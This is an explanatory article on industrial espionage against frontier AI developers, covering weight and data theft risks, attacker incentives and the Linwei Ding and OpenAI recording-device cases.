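# Industrial espionage, security breaches and illicit deals in AI development

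## Why valuable AI models attract thieves, and what dispersed development adds

Industrial espionage in artificial intelligence (AI) is the secret or unlawful acquisition of the models, methods, data and hardware that companies use to build AI systems. Its main targets are the frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train AI models at or near the highest current level of ability. A developer trains a model by processing very large amounts of text and other data on thousands of specialised chips. The result is a file of numbers that anyone with access can copy at almost no cost.

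Under US law, trade secret theft means taking valuable secret business information for someone else's economic benefit. The theft is economic espionage, a separate offence, if the thief intends or knows that it will benefit a foreign government or its agent. Some practices that developers and governments complain about are neither offence, but breach a contract or violate export controls, which require a government licence before certain goods or technology go to certain countries or buyers.

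### What a thief can take

Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, divides a developer's secrets into the finished model and the algorithms, data and hardware used to make it. Toner heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. The finished model consists of its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds. For a leading model, the file is probably several terabytes, so exfiltration (moving data out of a system without permission) is feasible but takes some effort. A thief with the file and enough chips to run it gets the model's abilities without the research team, the months of work or the expense of training, and can then alter the model. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, note that an attacker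 could retrain a stolen model until its safety measures no longer work. Developers' staff sometimes use "helpful-only" versions, which lack the public product's filters, and a thief who stole one of those could use it without that retraining.

The Cipher Brief's 2025 opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* says the Chinese state could use stolen model weights for military purposes, to search American software for unknown flaws, or to speed up Chinese AI research. Chinese developers could also use distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, to turn the stolen model into smaller and cheaper ones that need fewer of the advanced chips under US export controls. The piece bases its argument on China's motives and its record in other industries, and reports no actual theft of weights.

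Algorithmic insights (the methods, settings and know-how for training a model) take up far less space. Toner observes that one may fit into a single sentence of an internal message, and that researchers remember them when they change employers. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging and stole details of how the company develops its technology. Such knowledge is expensive to develop. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about $500 million of it paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went on experiments, artificial training data and basic research. A rival who knew what had worked could therefore reproduce the result for a fraction of the cost.

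Buck Shlegeris, in *How useful is the information you get*, doubts that the companies have so many important secrets. Models that anyone can download are not far behind the closed ones, although their developers have less computing power and worse data. Shlegeris, a safety researcher outside the companies, guesses that working inside one would be about as informative as seeing two and a half months into the future. But that is a long time for a company that spends billions of dollars a quarter. His guess also concerns knowledge that helps to make AI safe, and a competitor might value the engineering details that he sets aside as unimportant.

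Thieves can take training data in bulk. In April 2026 hackers stole four terabytes from Mercor, a company that supplies training data to leading US developers, and Toner judges that much of it could probably help train advanced models. A stolen chip design is of limited use without access to the most advanced factories, nearly all of which the Taiwanese company TSMC operates, whereas finished chips can be used immediately. Where export controls bar a sale, buyers can obtain chips illicitly through diversion, which means sending controlled goods to a buyer or country other than the one declared.

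A rival can exploit stolen business plans, such as a launch date, a price or the state of a contract negotiation, even though they don't help it train a model. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, so a dishonest trader could also profit from its unpublished results. Finally, access to a model is valuable even when the model stays on the developer's servers. Customers' programs send requests to it through an interface, the API, and a customer who collects enough answers can use them to train a competing model, a process called distillation. Toner stresses that distillation cannot yield the original model, but it lets a competitor shorten or skip some stages of its own work.

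### Who might want it

Among those who try to steal AI models, states have the most resources. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which draws on consultations with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research, describes a small number of private labs facing state attackers that no single company can handle alone. States recruit people who already work at the labs and also place their own people there through deceptive applications for remote jobs. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues disclose that some of them work for firms that sell AI security services, so they stand to gain if readers take the threat seriously. But the labs' own conduct also suggests that the threat is serious. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and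 that Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for roles that watch its own staff. Anthropic wrote in its stock market filing that it had already been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities". It also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join, but presented this only as a possibility.

Rival companies want the same things as states, but for commercial reasons, and they face greater legal risk than states do. Criminals may have no use for a model themselves, but they can demand a ransom for it or sell it to someone who has the chips to run it.

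Employees are also a risk, above all those about to leave for a competitor or to found their own company. They are part of what security specialists call the insider threat, the risk from people with legitimate access, such as staff, contractors and partners. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on tampered models, explains that insiders worry defenders so much because they start with valid credentials and know where things are, while an outside attacker must first break through a company's defences.

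According to *AI Integrity* (2026), a study of sabotage risks, states are deterred by the fear of being identified, which brings diplomatic damage and possible retaliation, and insiders are deterred by the fear of prosecution. When an intelligence service recruits an employee, most of the legal risk falls on the employee.

### Two meanings of dispersed development

Many rival companies build frontier models. Epoch AI counted five labs at the frontier of computing power in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. China also has several strong developers. Each company protects its weights and insights with its own defences, and staff move between companies.

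A single developer's work can also be dispersed. Anthropic has deliberately spread its computing over Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others, as an analyst explains in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*. This protects the company against a shortage of capacity, but it also means that more organisations run machines that may hold the weights. Outside testers and early customers also get access to some models before release. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small set of cybersecurity partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding software flaws.

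A dispute on the forum LessWrong concerned how many people might count as insiders because of this second kind of dispersal. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka inferred from the regions where cloud customers can use Claude that Anthropic ships its weights to many Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres. Anthropic's safety policy at the time promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams, but excluded "sophisticated" insiders from that promise, meaning those with access to systems that process the weights. Habryka estimated that if this exclusion covered cloud providers' employees, it applied to 2,000 to 3,000 people, where most readers would have assumed 50 to 100. One Anthropic employee replied that the company applies the same protections in the cloud as elsewhere. Another did not think that thousands of people at partner firms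 had authorised access to the weights. Neither gave details that an outsider could check, which is understandable for security reasons, so the number remains uncertain. Anthropic has since issued a new version of the policy.

The two kinds of dispersal overlap, because a developer's rival may also be its host. Google and SpaceX both rent computing capacity to Anthropic while running frontier labs of their own.

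### How the stakes have risen

According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts data up to July 2026, the most expensive single training run now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023. In 2024 Epoch AI forecast that the largest runs would pass $1 billion by 2027. Total spending on computing has grown faster than the cost of any one run. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of computing for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

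Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45% more than in the previous quarter, and has promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. In June, O'Brien (2026) of the Associated Press reported the company's valuation as $965 billion. These figures don't give the price of a set of weights, for which there is no open market. The company's value also depends on its customers, contracts and staff, which a thief would not get. Still, Gekker and colleagues think that weights could be worth billions.

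The best target may be a model the public has never seen. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it. Competition later shortened such delays, and outside testers had GPT-5 for three weeks before its launch in 2025. The gap seems to have widened again in 2026. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before its announcement on 7 April. Mills (2026) reported in November, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones and that staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The report cited more than two dozen unnamed sources. One of these unreleased models had just helped an Anthropic mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old.

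*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that half of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed the point thought companies would keep models capable of AI research to themselves, while only a fifth expected public release. One reason they gave was that others could distill a public model. Delaney and colleagues argue that as the gap between internal and public models widens, the internal ones become more attractive to steal, though they are probably no easier to steal than public ones and may be harder. Keeping a model internal may also reduce the number of places from which it can be stolen.

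### The attacker's sum

A simple inequality ties these figures to the behaviour of a thief. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds, *V* the value of the loot to the attacker, and *C* the cost of trying. The attempt pays when

*p* × *V* > *C*.

A 2% chance of obtaining something worth $1 billion is worth $20 million on average, so an attacker who cares only about the average result should be willing to spend up to that amount. If the value rises to $5 billion and the defences stay the same, the limit rises to $100 million. A developer whose models become more valuable must therefore improve its security to avoid becoming a more attractive target.

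*V* depends on who steals the model. The same file is worth a great deal to a state with large data centres, but to a criminal it is worth only what a buyer or a blackmailed owner will pay. *V* also falls over time. Epoch AI found that the best downloadable models of 2026 trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, so stealing a released model gives the thief only a few months' lead over free ones. For cyberattack skills, the lag was six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Stealing an unreleased model would give a longer lead.

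*C* includes the penalty for getting caught, multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Habryka considers a case in which 30% of Microsoft's share price depends on having the best model, stealing Anthropic's weights would raise its chance of having the best model by 10 percentage points, and the chance of discovery is 10%. The expected gain is then 3% of the company's value (0.3 × 0.1), and the theft pays unless discovery would destroy more than 30% of that value. The entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that executives would face prison and that the damage to Microsoft would far exceed any benefit. Habryka agreed that the bet looked poor at present, and guessed at a 6% chance that Microsoft, Google or Amazon would think such an attempt worth the risk within the following year. That estimate is one writer's intuition, and there is no evidence that any of the three has considered such a theft.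 The example still shows that the fear of discovery restrains a large company far more than the expense of the theft does.

Cost matters more to outside attackers, and AI is reducing it. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per attack. A browser attack is only one step towards stealing a developer's weights, but intrusions are made up of such steps. Anthropic (2026) reported in September that every class of attacker it investigated now uses a largely autonomous attack method that it had first seen in a suspected state campaign in 2025.

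### From one holder to many

Suppose that each holder of a valuable secret has a 5% chance of losing it to a thief in a given year, and that the holders' fortunes are independent. One holder gets through the year safely with probability 0.95, and two both do so with probability 0.95 × 0.95. For *n* holders with an annual risk *p*, the chance that at least one of them suffers a theft is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

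| Holders | Chance that none loses the secret | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 5 | 77% | 23% |
| 10 | 60% | 40% |
| 20 | 36% | 64% |

The 5% is illustrative. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, so there is no record from which to estimate a rate. (Leaks by people who had received weights legitimately are not counted here.) A successful spy leaves the victim unaware, so the absence of confirmed cases is weak evidence that *p* is small.

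The formula fits dispersal across data centres better than dispersal across companies. If twenty data centres hold identical copies of one model, a single theft gives away everything. Twenty rival companies hold different models, and a thief who robs the weakest company may get a model little better than one that is free to download. Insights are an intermediate case, since rivals often discover the same methods independently.

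Independence is the more doubtful assumption. Developers share suppliers, as the Mercor breach showed, and one intrusion at a supplier can expose several of them at once. If ten holders each still face a 5% risk, but part of it comes from a 2% chance that a common supplier fails and exposes them all, the chance of at least one theft falls from 40% to about 28%, because some of the losses now coincide. The average number of thefts stays at one every two years. But the worst case, in which all ten lose their secrets in the same year, now has a probability of at least 2%, whereas with independent holders it would practically never happen. If the supplier's 2% comes on top of each holder's own 5%, the chance of at least one theft rises to about 41%.

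Attackers also do not choose their targets at random. Suppose nine holders each face a 2% risk from a determined attempt and a tenth faces 15%. The average is 3.3%, but an attacker who can tell them apart and makes one attempt will target the tenth and succeed 15% of the time. Better security at the other nine would not reduce that risk, and a new holder would increase it only if it were weaker than the weakest so far. Such differences probably exist, since Bengio and colleagues note that some developers make no public security commitments, and outsiders have trouble measuring the security of the rest, even with a common scale such as the five security levels of the research institute RAND.

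The formula also keeps *p* fixed as *n* changes, which is unrealistic for an attacker with a limited budget. The attacker would have to divide their effort among twenty targets but could direct all of it at a single project holding everything, which would also justify a larger budget by the attacker's own calculation. The table therefore does not show whether concentrating development in fewer projects would reduce theft.

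## A Google engineer's theft of AI trade secrets: the Linwei Ding case

Linwei Ding, also known as Leon, is a former Google software engineer. While preparing to run a start-up in China, he copied more than a thousand confidential files about the data centres where Google trains its AI models. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding had meant to benefit the Chinese government. In September he sentenced Ding to just under a year in prison for the thefts. Both sides are appealing.

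The surviving verdict establishes that Ding stole trade secrets, but not every date and motive that prosecutors alleged. Most of the published detail comes from the prosecutors, chiefly from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025).

### A job offer and a start-up

Ding started work at Google on 13 May 2019. He wrote software that helped graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which many companies train AI models, run efficiently in Google's data centres. The job gave him legitimate access to confidential designs that Google restricted to staff who needed them. His contract forbade him from keeping such material after leaving or working on the side for a business related to Google's.

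Ding began uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account on 21 May 2022 and continued periodically until 2 May 2023. Before uploading, he copied the contents of internal documents into new files on his work laptop, which prosecutors said helped him avoid immediate detection. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* gives the government's count as 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. Prosecutors presented only 105 of the documents as trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*.

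In June 2022, about three weeks after the first upload, Ding received emails from the chief executive of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a young Chinese company that planned to make software to speed up AI work on GPUs. The emails indicated that the chief executive had offered him the job of chief technology officer, at 100,000 yuan a month (then about $14,800) plus a bonus and shares. Ding spent the following winter in China and joined meetings where Rongshu tried to raise money from investors.

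By the end of May 2023 he had founded a company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which proposed to build software that coordinates large numbers of chips to train a single model. He applied to MiraclePlus, a Beijing investment firm that runs a programme for start-ups, and in November an affiliate of the firm received 7% of Zhisuan in return for funding. Days later he pitched the company to investors at MiraclePlus's demonstration day. The Wire China's *The Moonlighter* (2026) calls this the most important presentation of his life. He then sent a Zhisuan chat group a document that mentioned experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He never told Google about either company.

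### What the files covered

Prosecutors sorted the trade secrets into seven categories. Three covered Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the AI chips that Google designs for itself: the chip's internal specifications, the machines and systems that Google builds from it, and the software that makes the chips work together. Two covered the corresponding machines and software for GPUs, which Google buys from another company. The remaining two covered a custom network card that moves data quickly between servers, and the card's software.

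The files described how to build and operate a computer large enough to train an AI model. None of the categories included model weights, so the files would not have given a thief a model to run. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) notes that Google meant some of the chip designs to give it an advantage over Amazon and Microsoft and to reduce its dependence on Nvidia. Without access to an advanced chip factory, a Chinese start-up could have done little with the TPU designs. The GPU documents were probably more immediately useful, since a company can buy GPUs and apply what it knows about connecting thousands of them.

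### How Google found out

On 2 December 2023, while in China, Ding uploaded more files from Google's network to a second personal account. Google noticed within six days. He told a company investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work and did not intend to leave, and he signed a statement that he had deleted all his copies. He did not mention the thousand files in the first account. According to trial evidence in VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, and therefore after signing the statement. He also booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January 2024.

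Ding resigned on 26 December. About three days later, Google learned that he had appeared on stage in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It cut off his access, locked his laptop and searched his network activity records, where it found his uploads from 2022 and 2023. Security video showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on three days in December when Ding was in China. The colleague said Ding had asked for this so that he would seem to be at work. The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January, the day before his flight.

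More than 19 months had passed since the first upload. Google's precautions were reasonable by ordinary standards. It monitored transfers out of its network, compared where employees logged in with where they scanned their badges, and limited network access for staff travelling in China. Its records contained evidence of the main theft, but the company apparently did not search them far enough back when the December upload raised an alarm. It found the earlier files only after it heard about the Beijing presentation.

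Vetting at hiring, also discussed in the case of a recording device at OpenAI, would probably not have helped, because the contacts that prosecutors described began three years after Ding joined. Ding was also an unusually visible thief. If he had stopped copying in May 2023 and not appeared on stage, he might have left Google without anyone discovering what he had taken. His case is therefore little evidence that a more disciplined spy would be caught.

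### The charges and the defence

Prosecutors first indicted Ding in March 2024. At the time, in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested*, US Attorney Ismail Ramsey accused him of working "to enrich himself and two companies" in China. The February 2025 indictment expanded the case to fourteen counts, one of theft and one of economic espionage for each category of secrets.

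Prosecutors supported the espionage counts with documents Ding wrote for Zhisuan in late 2023. In November he circulated slides that cited Chinese government policies promoting AI. In December he prepared an application to a government-backed talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help China reach an international level of computing power. A company memo from the same month listed government agencies and universities among the customers Zhisuan hoped to win. The indictment does not allege that a Chinese official requested the files, or that Ding gave them to Rongshu or a government body.

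Before the trial, Ding's lawyers argued that he could not have committed economic espionage, because no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Chhabria rejected this in 2025, Courthouse News reported, because the statute does not require any dealings with a government, despite the word "espionage" in its title. But he also said in April 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. That June, Law360 reported, he called it "dubious" that Ding had been trying to benefit China rather than himself.

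At the 11-day trial, defence lawyer Grant Fondo told the jury that Ding had never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them. "The government is asking you to speculate," he said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The defence also argued that the documents were not trade secrets. Under US law, information is a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it. The jury rejected both arguments and convicted Ding on every count.

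### What each offence requires

The two offences are in neighbouring sections of the same federal statute and cover the same acts. They differ mainly in what the thief must have intended or known.

| Element | Trade secret theft (section 1832) | Economic espionage (section 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| The act | Knowingly taking, copying or receiving a trade secret without permission | The same |
| Who is to benefit | The thief intends an economic benefit for anyone except the owner | The thief intends or knows that the act will benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent of one |
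| Harm to the owner | The thief intends or knows that the act will injure the owner | No such element |
| Link to trade | The secret relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce | No such element |
| Maximum penalty per count for an individual | 10 years and $250,000 | 15 years and $5 million |

For theft, "anyone except the owner" includes the thief. The thief does not have to succeed in using the secret, because the charge depends on his purpose in taking it. Fondo's point that Ding never used the documents was therefore relevant to Ding's purpose, but it could not defeat the theft charges by itself. The jury also had contrary evidence, including Ding's message about replicating Google's platform.

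To convict Ding of economic espionage, prosecutors had to prove that he intended or knew that his thefts would benefit the Chinese state. Benefiting Rongshu and Zhisuan was not enough, because they were private companies and the law covers a company only if a foreign government largely owns, controls or directs it, or if it acts as the government's agent.

### Why the espionage convictions fell

Chhabria ruled on 20 August 2026 that the evidence of that intent or knowledge was insufficient, but upheld the theft convictions. A judge may overturn a guilty verdict for insufficient evidence only if no reasonable jury could have reached it.

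Prosecutors had told the jury that Ding committed the thefts between May 2022 and April 2023, but their evidence that he hoped to work with Chinese state bodies dated from September 2023 onwards. At a hearing in June, Chhabria called it a "real stretch" to infer what Ding had intended in April from what he did in the autumn, Courthouse News reported.

In one of the government's two replies, prosecutor Casey Boome argued that a jury could reasonably find that Ding had planned from the start to make his own company succeed by working with the state. This is possible, since people often form a plan long before they write it down. But Ding's known prospect in 2022 was a job at Rongshu, and there is no sign that Zhisuan existed yet. His ambition for a better-paid career explains the copying at least as well, which leaves a reasonable doubt.

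Prosecutors also pointed to the download to Ding's own computer in December 2023, by which time he was courting state customers. Prosecutor Molly Priedeman called the download another means of committing the same crime. Chhabria thought the crime had been complete in April, and that the government had never told the jury that the download was itself a theft. Fondo said prosecutors could have fixed the problem at trial "with a few sentences". If he is right, the espionage counts failed partly because of how the government presented its case, and better-prepared prosecutors could convict a similar defendant. They would still have to persuade a court that applying for a state grant or hoping to sell to state universities, both of which many ordinary Chinese technology companies do, shows an intent to benefit the government.

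Ding's clumsiness also helped him. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Adams and Brown (2026) conclude in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that a defendant's ineptitude can weaken the proof that he meant to benefit a foreign government. Presumably this is because haphazard copying seems inconsistent with a long-term plan to serve a state.

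Some reports overstated what prosecutors had to prove. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* attributes the result to a failure to prove that Ding "was working for China". Under Chhabria's 2025 ruling, prosecutors did not have to prove that. A thief who acts alone can commit economic espionage if he knows that a foreign government will benefit. The acquittal shows how hard it is to prove even this weaker claim when the evidence consists of business plans and slides. Proving that a state directed a theft would usually require messages, payments or a witness, which competent intelligence services try not to leave behind.

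Ding's other challenges failed. In June 2026 Chhabria rejected his claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, Law360 reported. Later that month the judge refused to acquit him of the thefts or order a new trial, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

### The sentence and the appeals

On 1 September 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Ding must also spend two years under supervision after his release and pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). In *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, which ABC News published in 2026, the Associated Press rounded the prison term to 12 months. The theft counts alone carried a maximum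 of 70 years if served consecutively, although judges rarely impose sentences close to such totals.

This punishment is a modest deterrent. The payments total about thirteen months of the salary Rongshu had offered, and a successful start-up could have earned Ding far more. He also lost his job and spent two and a half years as a criminal defendant, and he now has a criminal record, which may worry a well-paid engineer more than the fine does. But only thieves caught within reach of a US court face these consequences. Ding was nine days from a one-way flight when Google learned of his presentation, so an engineer considering a similar theft might reasonably see the case mainly as a reason to leave the country sooner.

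The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his conviction. The appeal court will apply the same test as Chhabria, whether any reasonable jury could have convicted, and must read the evidence in the prosecution's favour. The Next Web, however, calls the standard for a government appeal demanding. If the court disagrees with Chhabria, it can restore the jury's verdict without a second trial, and Ding would be sentenced again.

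### Sanctions on five Chinese entities

On 19 October 2026 the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on the company that runs MiraclePlus, and on three investment partnerships connected with MiraclePlus. It acted under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023. According to VOA Chinese, the act requires the government to penalise foreign persons who engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. The State Department found that Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in or benefited from such theft on or after 5 January 2023. That period includes the last four months of Ding's uploads and the download in December, but not the first seven months of uploads.

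The act does not require proof that a foreign government benefited, and officials apply it without a jury, so Chhabria's ruling two months earlier was no obstacle. Sanctions can also reach people whom prosecutors cannot. According to Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions*, lawsuits and prosecutions often fall short when the thieves, or those who profit from the theft, are abroad. The government had first used the act in February 2026, against a Russian broker of stolen trade secrets and two companies, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

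*Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), a notice from OFAC, the Treasury office that administers sanctions, sets out the penalties for the MiraclePlus partnerships. The measures freeze any property under US jurisdiction and prohibit almost all transactions except imports of goods. They also restrict bank loans, payments and foreign exchange, and bar Americans from buying significant amounts of the partnerships' shares or debt. EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026) reports that the parties have until 19 January 2027 to wind down some existing dealings.

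These penalties probably matter more to MiraclePlus, an investment firm that may want American partners or dollar payments, than to a small start-up whose founder is going to prison. But the public evidence against MiraclePlus is weaker. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) reports that the firm gave Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake, after Ding claimed in his application to have experience with Google's internal technology. That claim alone did not reveal a theft, because an engineer may lawfully use general skills from a former job. However, Ding was still a Google employee when he applied, and a careful investor would have asked questions. Other investors now have a financial reason to ask them, which may discourage future thefts more than Ding's prison term.

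China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and promised unspecified "necessary measures." It also denied that the country's progress in AI had anything to do with stolen trade secrets. The Ding case cannot settle that wider dispute, because no evidence has emerged that his files contributed to a working Chinese system.

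## The recording device in an OpenAI conference room

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer, is awaiting trial in San Francisco on a charge of hiding an audio recorder in a conference room that OpenAI's executives used. He has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage or trade secret theft, and nobody has shown that a foreign government was involved. Unlike Linwei Ding's case, in which a jury reached a verdict, Alfozan's has not yet gone before a jury.

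### What the complaint alleges

Alfozan joined OpenAI in July 2025. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found the recorder on 30 September 2026, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of a television. OpenAI concluded that someone had installed it around 28 September. The recorder's contents were encrypted.

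The room had no camera at the time, so the case that Alfozan installed the device is circumstantial. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) reports the complaint's account. Other cameras in the office recorded Alfozan near the room nearly a dozen times in September, although he was not authorised to enter it or attend its meetings. He had also used a workplace software tool to ask about the company's buildings, meeting rooms and calendars. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, which filmed him entering and checking behind the television on 5 October. In the same period, he left a bag unattended in another room. Staff opened it and found his wallet, his identification and a second, similar recorder. OpenAI says it used its own AI models to identify the device and where it had come from. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him.

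A caption in KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* says the 5 October footage shows Alfozan planting the recorder, which is impossible because OpenAI had found it five days earlier. The footage is still damaging because few employees would have an innocent reason to look behind that television, and the second recorder is even harder to explain.

Investigators also say that Alfozan used his wife's chatbot account to research how to build the device. The alleged queries, listed in the Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*, covered continuous recording, recording triggered by speech, live listening through a web browser, and encrypting a memory card and recovering the audio from it later. Leavy (2026), in *OpenAI spy scandal marks new front in espionage*, writes that the chatbot was OpenAI's own.

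Alfozan is charged only with "using or endeavoring to use" a device to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. Because an attempt is enough, prosecutors don't have to prove that the recorder captured anything valuable. The espionage counts against Ding failed on the question of who would have benefited, but prosecutors don't have to prove that in this case, so a conviction could leave Alfozan's motive unknown.

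### The Saudi contacts and the dispute over bail

On 19 October magistrate judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held until trial because of a "significant" risk that he would not appear in court, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). Prosecutors had relied on his ties to Saudi Arabia. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report, reports their claim that he was in frequent WhatsApp contact throughout 2025 and 2026 with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family, who was allegedly recruiting him for a job on a forthcoming Saudi AI initiative. In May the royal wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the US did, and Alfozan replied "100", which prosecutors took to mean that he agreed. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles also offered to cover his bail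 in full, which Tse compared to a blank cheque.

Prosecutors also said that Alfozan had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia, dated 12 October, for himself, his wife and their infant son. After his arrest, his wife and son left without him on business-class tickets that a Saudi military official had bought, according to prosecutors cited in CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. The defence says that the official is a brother-in-law of Alfozan's wife, and that she left because of a visa problem and plans to return, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026).

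These facts bear on whether Alfozan might flee, but they are weak evidence that he spied for Saudi Arabia. The quoted messages are about a job. A government trying to build an AI industry would naturally approach its citizens at leading American companies, and many employees consider such offers. If Alfozan did plant the recorder, he might have wanted OpenAI's plans to use in his next job, without anyone in Riyadh asking for them.

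He pleaded not guilty on 6 November. On 17 November Judge Vince Chhabria, who also presided over Ding's trial, set a trial date of 20 January 2027 and said he was worried that the defence was not receiving all the evidence it should (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). Prosecutors are contesting the defence's plan to review evidence with Claude, the AI model of OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

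Alfozan's lawyer, David Rizk, then asked Tse to release him. Rizk wrote that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that his client was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors objected that Rizk was treating their investigation as complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which draws on CNBC's coverage. On 24 November Tse granted release on a $1 million bond, saying, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now." Alfozan must wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California. He is to pay half of the bond, and three long-term friends guarantee the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026).

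Prosecutors had presented no evidence of spying, but the consulate's letter did show a tie to the Saudi government. The Jerusalem Post therefore goes too far when it explains the release by saying that they had presented no proof of such ties. The next day, prosecutors asked the court to send him back to jail, arguing that he had as little reason to stay in the country as in October, and the court scheduled a hearing for 3 December. His lawyer replied that he was obeying every condition and would not flee, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026).

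### A "sophisticated" device or a $14 circuit board

OpenAI described the recorder as sophisticated, designed to evade detection, and equipped with advanced encryption and audio monitoring. It also said it had evidence that Alfozan planned to place more devices around the building. Leavy, citing the San Francisco Standard, identifies the recorder as a $14 Chinese-made development board, the kind of small programmable circuit that hobbyists buy.

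A $14 board suggests someone working alone, especially if he had to ask a chatbot how to assemble it, whereas a purpose-built bug would suggest a maker with specialised skills and money, such as an intelligence service or one of its suppliers. A state could still be responsible, because an intelligence service might prefer parts that anyone can buy and that reveal nothing about the buyer. But a competent service would probably have supplied a finished device and warned its agent not to leave a spare in a bag with his identification. The board's Chinese origin means very little, since China makes a large share of the world's cheap electronics.

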